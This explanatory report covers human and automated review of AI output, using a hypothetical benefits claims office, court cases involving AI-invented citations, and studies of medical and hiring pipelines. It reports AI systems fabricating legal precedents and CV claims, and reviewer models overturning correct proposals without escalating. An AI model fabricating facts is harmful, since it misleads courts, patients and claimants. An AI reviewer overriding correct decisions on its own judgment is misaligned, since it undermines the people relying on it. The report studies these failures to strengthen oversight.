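Court records show human review failing in a case with real consequences. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a United States federal appeals court, ruled on an order in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a challenge to a Mississippi law on teaching about diversity. The law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) lists the order's errors, including a citation to a nonexistent appeal decision, invented extracts from the law, and declarations from fictitious people.

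The lower court said that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the draft should never have entered the court's records. The draft got past whatever checks the judge's office had. The lower court called the errors clerical, but the Fifth Circuit disagreed, cancelled a preliminary injunction in the case and ordered that another judge take over.

An English case from 2026 shows how an error can pass several readers. In *Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiova*, an extradition appeal, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited two court decisions that do not exist (Irwin Mitchell, *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk*, 2026). The CPS said that the citations probably came from AI, but that the critical failure was that a reviewing lawyer did not check the document properly (Rowe, *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*).

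Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* explains that a junior barrister then repeated the false citations in a second document. The court had both documents when it considered whether to allow the appeal to proceed, and nobody noticed the error. Before the main hearing, the junior barrister questioned the citations, and the other side did so shortly afterwards. Each earlier reader may have assumed that somebody else had checked them.

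A second prosecutor's error came to light that autumn, in a challenge to a decision to prosecute a child. UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*, relaying a Guardian report, says the invented precedent probably came from an AI-generated summary in an internet search. CPS policy already required human review of AI output. The prosecutor said she had meant an older, real decision. The judges called this explanation unsatisfactory but found that the error had not affected the outcome.

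The legal profession had received a clear warning by then. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the Divisional Court dealt with two earlier cases under its power to enforce lawyers' duties. HeadTopics' *CPS Prosecutor Cites Fictitious AI Case in High Court Rape Trial* reports that Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave that judgment, urged the professional bodies in June 2025 to consider action.

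These cases show that such failures occur, but not how often. UA.News reports that one British register has 101 entries, some of which are only likely or disputed AI errors. The register's keeper thinks the true number may be higher, because many lower courts do not publish their decisions. Nobody has counted the documents that lawyers prepared with AI and checked successfully.

The CPS reviewed 78 other cases linked to the lawyer in *Tobosaru* and found no concerns. If the cases were independent and the review missed nothing, the 3/n rule would put an upper bound of about 3.8% on that lawyer's rate of similar errors, but the bound would not apply to other lawyers.

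Software could have caught these citations more reliably than a tired reader by looking each one up in a database of judgments. A lawyer would still have to read the decisions that do exist to check whether they support the argument.

### The legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

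The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, including public authorities' decisions about benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An EU public body doing the claims office's work could well fall into the first category.

Article 14 does not specify what share of errors a reviewer must catch. An office could warn its officers about automation bias and give them a button to overrule the model, and they might still miss two-thirds of its mistakes. The doctors in the GPT-4o trial had training and were free to ignore the model's advice.

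### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time, but none of these experiments shows how much. Recchia and colleagues cite a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that mental load worsens automation bias. An editorial on the imaging study argued that time pressure would probably compound such errors. But the doctors in the GPT-4o trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that pace, reviewing all 10,000 claims would take the office 750 hours a year.

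Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the model under review. An officer who read only the summary of the taxi claim would miss the clinic's condition. Direct evidence for this in human reviewers is limited, but the speech-recognition result fits it, and so does Recchia and colleagues' finding that people did well when they knew things the model did not. But access alone isn't enough, since Biro's physicians had each patient's message in front of them, and people who researched answers online became surer of wrong ones. An office could make reviewers more likely to catch errors by asking them a specific question, such as "Which sentence in the clinic's letter confirms the taxi?"

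Reviewers need the authority to refuse, because an officer who can't stop a payment can only record her disagreement. All reviewers in the medical experiments were free to reject the advice, so the experiments don't measure the effect of that freedom. Offices can unintentionally weaken this authority by requiring a written justification when an officer overrules the model but not when she agrees with it, which makes agreeing less work.

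Reviewers who form their own view before seeing a recommendation should be less easily swayed by it. Recchia and colleagues list delaying the advice among the remedies that earlier researchers have proposed. All of their own participants gave probabilities before talking to the model, so the study can't show whether doing so helped. The benefit is plausible but needs a direct trial.

In the claims office, an officer could read the letters first and enter the date, the receipt number and any condition in the clinic's confirmation. Software would then compare her record with the model's. For the taxi claim she might write "April or May?", "none" and "only when sedated", all of which would conflict with the model's record. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so the office might reserve it for refusals and large payments.

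The office can measure how well review works by planting test errors, as most of the experiments above did. Suppose the office adds 50 faulty recommendations to its officers' work over a year and the officers catch 30. The estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. If the officers also find 200 real errors that year, the best estimate of the real total is 200/0.6, or about 333, which leaves about 133 undetected.

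That estimate assumes planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If every planted error were an impossible date, the test would overstate how many real errors officers catch, so the office should include missing conditions and plausible wrong readings, preferably copied from past mistakes. Regular tests might also keep officers alert by making errors less rare, but none of these studies tested that. The office must tell officers that tests occur, and its software must remove every planted claim before any money is paid.

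## How should checks and fallbacks be combined, and what risk remains?

For software that maps out arguments, *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) recommends exact checks on every output, then a logical solver, then a language-model reviewer where doubt remains, and finally a person. In the experiments, the model reviewer found almost every structural fault, but it also flagged one in ten correct outputs as faulty and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical input. The researchers have not yet tested the full sequence.

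The order mainly affects cost. How many errors remain depends on which cases each check gets to see.

### The claims office from end to end

Suppose the invented office uses three layers, with these invented rates:

1. Rules stop 150 of the 500 wrong recommendations and none of the right ones. Staff redo the 150 claims correctly, which leaves 350 errors.
2. A judge model reads the other 9,850 claims alongside the letters. It flags 70% of the wrong ones (245) and 10% of the 9,500 right ones (950).
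3. Officers review the 1,195 flagged claims. They miss 35% of the wrong ones, so about 86 errors get through.

The office acts on the remaining 8,655 claims without review, and 105 of those are wrong. Together with the 86, that leaves about 191 errors, or 1.9% of all claims.

Multiplying the three miss rates gives a much lower number: 500 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.35 is about 37. That would be correct if every error had to get past every layer. But in this office, an error that the judge misses never reaches an officer. The share of the 350 errors that survives is therefore

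0.30 + (0.70 × 0.35) = 0.545

which gives 191. To get down to 37, the office would have to decide every flagged claim correctly and also have officers read the 8,655 unflagged ones, where they would miss 35% of the 105 errors.

Even 37 might be too low for such an office, because checks often miss the same errors. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that multi-stage pipelines leave this problem uncontrolled. Officers who catch 65% of the errors that the judge flags may catch a far smaller share of those it misses, since a dropped condition is hard for both to detect.

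### Choosing how many claims to flag

The office can lower the judge's threshold so the judge flags more claims. The table keeps the officers' miss rate at 35% and uses invented rates for the judge.

| Wrong claims flagged | Right claims flagged | Claims to review | Errors never flagged | Errors officers miss | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 460 | 175 | 61 | 236 |
| 70% | 10% | 1,195 | 105 | 86 | 191 |
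| 85% | 25% | 2,673 | 53 | 104 | 157 |
| 95% | 50% | 5,083 | 18 | 116 | 134 |
| 100% | 100% | 9,850 | 0 | 123 | 123 |

Moving from the first row to the second takes about 16 extra reviews for each error removed, while moving from the fourth to the last takes about 420. No threshold gets the total below 123, because officers miss 35% of the errors even when they read every claim.

The miss rate probably won't stay at 35% as officers get more claims to review. If they had 2,673 claims and missed half of the wrong ones, 201 errors would remain, more than with 1,195 claims. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, faced this risk with software that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. As Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, early versions raised too many serious alerts about gaps in patients' histories,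 and clinicians may start ignoring alerts that appear too often. Penda loosened the standard for histories and kept compulsory pop-ups for likely or severe harm. Clinicians can choose whether to open the milder alerts.

Rechecking flags can also reduce the number of reports people have to review. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, a single prompt flagged 192 of 1,000 radiology reports, and 6.3% of those contained a real error. A version that first extracted the relevant text and then rechecked each flag left 88 reports for people to read, of which 15.9% contained a real error. The number of real errors found stayed between 12 and 14. The test used stored reports, so it doesn't show how radiologists would respond to the flags.

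*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76% of a model's checks on application forms needed no human intervention because they were either correct or obviously wrong. This figure may overstate the work saved, since an office can skip reviewing the correct checks only if it can identify them before anyone looks.

### When review makes results worse

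The calculation for the claims office assumes that officers never overturn a correct recommendation. If they overturned 2% of the 950 correct recommendations they reviewed, they would add 19 errors, for a total of 210. They correct 159 wrong recommendations, so if they overturned more than about 17% of the correct ones, the office would make fewer errors without their review.

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested how much this damage depends on a reviewer's authority. A language model reviewed a proposal to pick one of seven options. The best option was the one with the best overall result among those within a fixed limit. Each task had three versions, in which the proposal was the best option, broke the limit, or stayed within the limit but wasn't the best.

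Ali then applied two rules to the same review. Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation became the decision. Under an evidence gate, the recommendation became the decision only if software confirmed that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement didn't. The table gives counts out of 96.

| Task | Reviewer | Best proposals that broad authority spoiled | Improvements that the gate blocked |
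|---|---|---|---|
| Policy affecting seven parties | Qwen3-8B | 85 | 2 |
| Policy affecting seven parties | Mistral-Small-24B | 85 | 6 |
| Public projects under a budget | Qwen3-8B | 57 | 49 |
| Public projects under a budget | Mistral-Small-24B | 39 | 84 |

The gate spoiled no correct proposals, as its design guarantees. It also kept nearly all the successful repairs of proposals that broke the limit. However, it blocked improvements to acceptable proposals, and for the public projects the loss was large.

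The reviewers may have changed so much because the form asked them for a recommendation, so Ali let them choose to retain, replace or escalate. Qwen then kept all 48 of the best proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 proposals that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 of the best proposals with worse ones, and three of the replacements broke the limit. Neither model escalated any case.

When the models made their own proposals for the policy tasks, Qwen's review under broad authority corrected 2 wrong choices and made 7 right ones wrong. Mistral's review corrected 6 and made 4 right ones wrong. These were small models on artificial tasks with answers that software could calculate, so the rates are weak evidence about claims officers.

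The office could still easily adopt the gate itself. It could let a reviewer overturn a recommendation only if she names the condition the model got wrong and cites the evidence in the file. Any other disagreement would go to a second officer. The office should also require her to cite evidence from the file when she agrees.

Automatic correction can do similar damage. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease while a cheaper model checked each claim against European guidelines. The pipeline rewrote rejected claims up to three times. Across 12 runs per question, the checker initially rejected 606 claims, but a manual audit found that only 284 of them were hallucinations. Among the claims the checker still rejected in the final answers, 49 were real errors,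 and the corrections had introduced 17 of those.

Those 49 errors were in 32 of the 1,920 answers, which gives the published error rate of 1.7%. But that rate leaves out errors the checker accepted. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts found that five were wrong. After weighting the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 450 claims. That is roughly one for every four answers, so the share of answers with an error was probably well above 1.7%.

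A similar system, in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, turned no true facts into false ones in three of its four test sets. In the fourth, which used complex cancer cases, it turned 17% of the true facts it had wrongly flagged into false ones.

### What to do with a stopped claim

Stopping a claim doesn't decide it, so the office needs a fallback, and every fallback can fail.

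Asking the claimant is the natural choice when only she knows the answer, but she may never reply clearly, so the office needs a deadline and another fallback for when it passes.

How well retrying works depends largely on how reliably the new attempt is checked. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. It produced valid plans for 40 of 100 problems at the first attempt, and for 88 after exact software checked its plans and returned the errors for revision. When GPT-4 judged the plans itself, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. GPT-4 is an old model, but retries still depend on whether the check is exact or unreliable.

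A simpler system can take over tasks that don't need a language model. Developers of hospital software in Taiwan found that a model sometimes invented an average body temperature when preparing nurses' handover notes. According to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, they tried stricter prompts and compulsory review by nurses, still judged the risk unacceptable, and now show the recorded vital signs directly. Simple systems, however, handle only a narrow range of cases. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's earlier rule-based reminders raised adherence to certain guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, but the reminders couldn't handle the variety of patients that clinicians see.

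Referring a claim to staff brings in fresh evidence, but staff can run out of time. The invented office normally sends its officers 1,345 claims a year, or about five per working day. If the model went out of service, they would receive all 40 of a day's claims. Correcting a draft may also take longer than starting again. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports this concern from a study of 146,000 patient conversations. A doctor on the team guesses that a draft saves substantial time only if physicians edit less than 30% of it, but the researchers have not yet measured the time.

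Holding a claim gives the office time to find evidence, but the claimant bears the hardship of waiting, and staff may overlook the claim unless software tracks how long it has been held. Checks also add delay. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites a medical system in which mandatory web searches cut hallucinations from about 10% to 3% but made responses three to five times slower.

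A safe default is what the office does when it can't settle a claim in time. For a payment system, the obvious choice is to pay nothing.

### Refusal is a decision

Refusing the taxi claim protects the office's money, but it may leave a patient without £46 that she is entitled to. Suppose we value the risk that she then misses her next appointment at £92 (an invented figure). A wrong refusal would cost £138, compared with £46 for a wrong payment. If q is the chance that the claim is valid, refusing does less expected harm only when

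138q < 46(1 − q)

which means that q must be below 25%. Above that, paying is the less harmful default. Like the answering threshold for a model, the cut-off depends on the costs of both mistakes, and the office should usually write to her before using either default.

Refusal can also become permanent by accident. The woman's claim arrived 77 days after 4 May, so if that was the date, she has 13 days left to file a new one. If the office refused by default and she took three weeks to find her receipt, a new claim would be too late. The office can avoid this by keeping the old claim open with its original arrival date. Wrong refusals are also easier to overlook, because a claimant who gives up leaves no further trace in the office's records.

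### Limiting the harm of errors that remain

Appeals can reduce residual risk without reducing the number of errors, because they undo part of the harm. Suppose the office's 191 errors consist of 141 wrong payments that cost £30 each and 50 wrong refusals that do £200 of harm each, for a total of £14,230. If 30 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and win, but the delay still does each of them £40 of harm, the total falls to £9,430. The other 20 don't appeal, so they get no benefit. Refusal letters should therefore explain in plain terms how to appeal.

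Reversible actions work the same way. An office can hold a payment for a day before releasing it, or ask for the money back later, though recovering £46 from a patient who has already spent it may also cause harm.

Spending limits cap the damage from a fault that affects many claims at once. With 40 claims a day and a £200 limit on each, a fault that inflated every fare could cost £8,000 in a day. A separate daily limit would cap the loss at £2,000. Samani and Atkeson point out that the system must enforce such limits independently of the language model. The daily limit also needs its own fallback, because a busy day could exhaust it and delay legitimate payments.

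### Layered checks in the field

Penda's software reverses the usual arrangement by having a model check clinicians' decisions. Korom and colleagues compared clinicians who had the software with clinicians who didn't across 39,849 visits, and independent physicians rated the notes. Clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from roughly 55% to 48%, so many errors remained. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

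The design of the alerts affected how much clinicians used the tool. An earlier version required them to click a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The version in the study ran automatically. During the study, the share of visits in which clinicians with the tool first received a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they learned to avoid some errors before the software flagged them.

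WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that in a later randomised trial of nearly 10,000 patient visits, a panel of physicians again rated decisions as better when clinicians had the tool. Treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, were 23% lower with the tool, but there were too few to rule out chance. One of the researchers said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Fewer errors in clinicians' decisions are therefore good evidence that the check works, but weaker evidence that patients are better off.

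*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) replayed 100 past support conversations several times each. Simpler versions of the system hallucinated in 4.8% to 6.2% of responses, and the full system in less than 0.1%. But a judge model counted the hallucinations, and in a separate test LinkedIn's automatic evaluation agreed with human labels 87% of the time. A judge with that accuracy can't reliably measure a rate below 0.1%, and repeated runs of the same 100 conversations are not independent cases.

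The live test is better evidence of a benefit. Over two weeks, LinkedIn gave the new system to a random half of its users, and the share of requests sent to the right destination was 30.6 percentage points higher with it. But the new system changed the prompts, the search and the evaluation together, so we can't tell from the test how much the checks contributed. The test also didn't include a hallucination rate among its main measures.

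Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, tested two kinds of safeguard separately in a controlled experiment where a model rewrote invented CVs to suit a job. With an ordinary prompt, 96.7% of the outputs contained at least one unsupported claim. Adding strict factual instructions to the prompt reduced this share to 50.0%. In another group, human review reduced it from 96.7% to 75.0%.

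| Safeguard | Unsupported claims per CV without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | 6.80 | 0.92 |
| Human review | 6.88 | 2.82 |

The researcher was also the reviewer and had a list of each candidate's true claims. The review removed every invented name or identity, but only about half of the plausible new claims. In one of the 60 cases, it added a fabrication to a clean CV, and in another, the reviewer confirmed the text without reviewing it. Takano did not test the two safeguards together, and estimating their combined effect by multiplying their separate effects would repeat the mistake that gave a figure of 37 errors instead of 191.

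### Finding the errors that got through

In the example, 1.2% of the 8,655 claims that the office acts on without review are wrong, but a real office would know this only from a random audit. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

audited claims. If p is 1%, the formula gives:

| Margin | Range around 1% | Claims to audit |
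|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 0% to 2% | 380 |
| ±0.5 points | 0.5% to 1.5% | 1,520 |
| ±0.25 points | 0.75% to 1.25% | 6,090 |

If the office audited 100 claims, it would have a 37% chance of finding no errors. An audit of 380 could hardly distinguish a nearly perfect system from one with twice the expected errors. About 1,500 claims is a more useful minimum, which at ten minutes each would take 250 hours a year.

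Early field tests often find no failures in a small sample. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes 98 conversations between patients and a Google chatbot, in which supervising clinicians never had to intervene for safety. By the 3/n rule, the true intervention rate could still be as high as about 3%. The researchers flagged one hallucination, which is consistent with a rate from 0.03% to 5.6%.

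The auditors need to decide each claim from the letters before they see the model's recommendation. If they missed 35% of errors, as the office's reviewers do, they would report a rate of 0.8% instead of 1.2%. The office can plant errors to estimate the share they miss. Claims that have passed several checks still belong in the sample. *Dual Optimal* (2026), which describes the making of a training dataset, reports an audit in which up to 10.8% of examples still had a fault after passing both a model and a human reviewer.

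Auditing suspicious claims finds more errors per hour than auditing claims at random. In Masimov and colleagues' audit, 27% of the accepted claims that a second model disputed were wrong, compared with 2% of the others. The office can audit a larger share of disputed claims than of other claims if it weights the results, because treating the audited claims as a random sample would overstate the error rate.

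Spreading 1,520 audits over a year gives about 127 a month, which is too few to detect a sudden change quickly. Suppose the office raises an alarm when it finds at least four errors in a month. At a true error rate of 1%, it would raise a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the rate doubled to 2%, it would have only a 25% chance of noticing each month. A sudden rise in appeals might reveal the problem sooner.

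The office should track the answer rate alongside the error rate. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes how developers of customer-support agents test new versions on live customers and then have people review the conversations. Their target is critical errors in fewer than 5% of the reviewed segments.

A change of model, prompt or population calls for new tests as well as recalibration. When Takano tried a newer model with the ordinary prompt, 90.0% of its CVs still contained an unsupported claim, but none had an invented identity. A check designed around the old model's most obvious errors would therefore have been less useful for the newer one. *AURA* (2026), which describes a tool for engineers who maintain recommendation software, advises keeping every version of a prompt and comparing new results with past ones before changing models. LinkedIn introduces changes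 in stages, starting with new, low-traffic tasks, and can return to the previous version if a check fails.

Past failures make good test cases. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) sends unresolved conversations to staff, who mark which evidence would have answered the question. The developers use these records for review and replay tests, but the system can't use them to rewrite its own rules. The claims office could do the same with the taxi claim, rerunning it whenever the prompt changes. The office would also need fresh letters whenever a new clinic joins.
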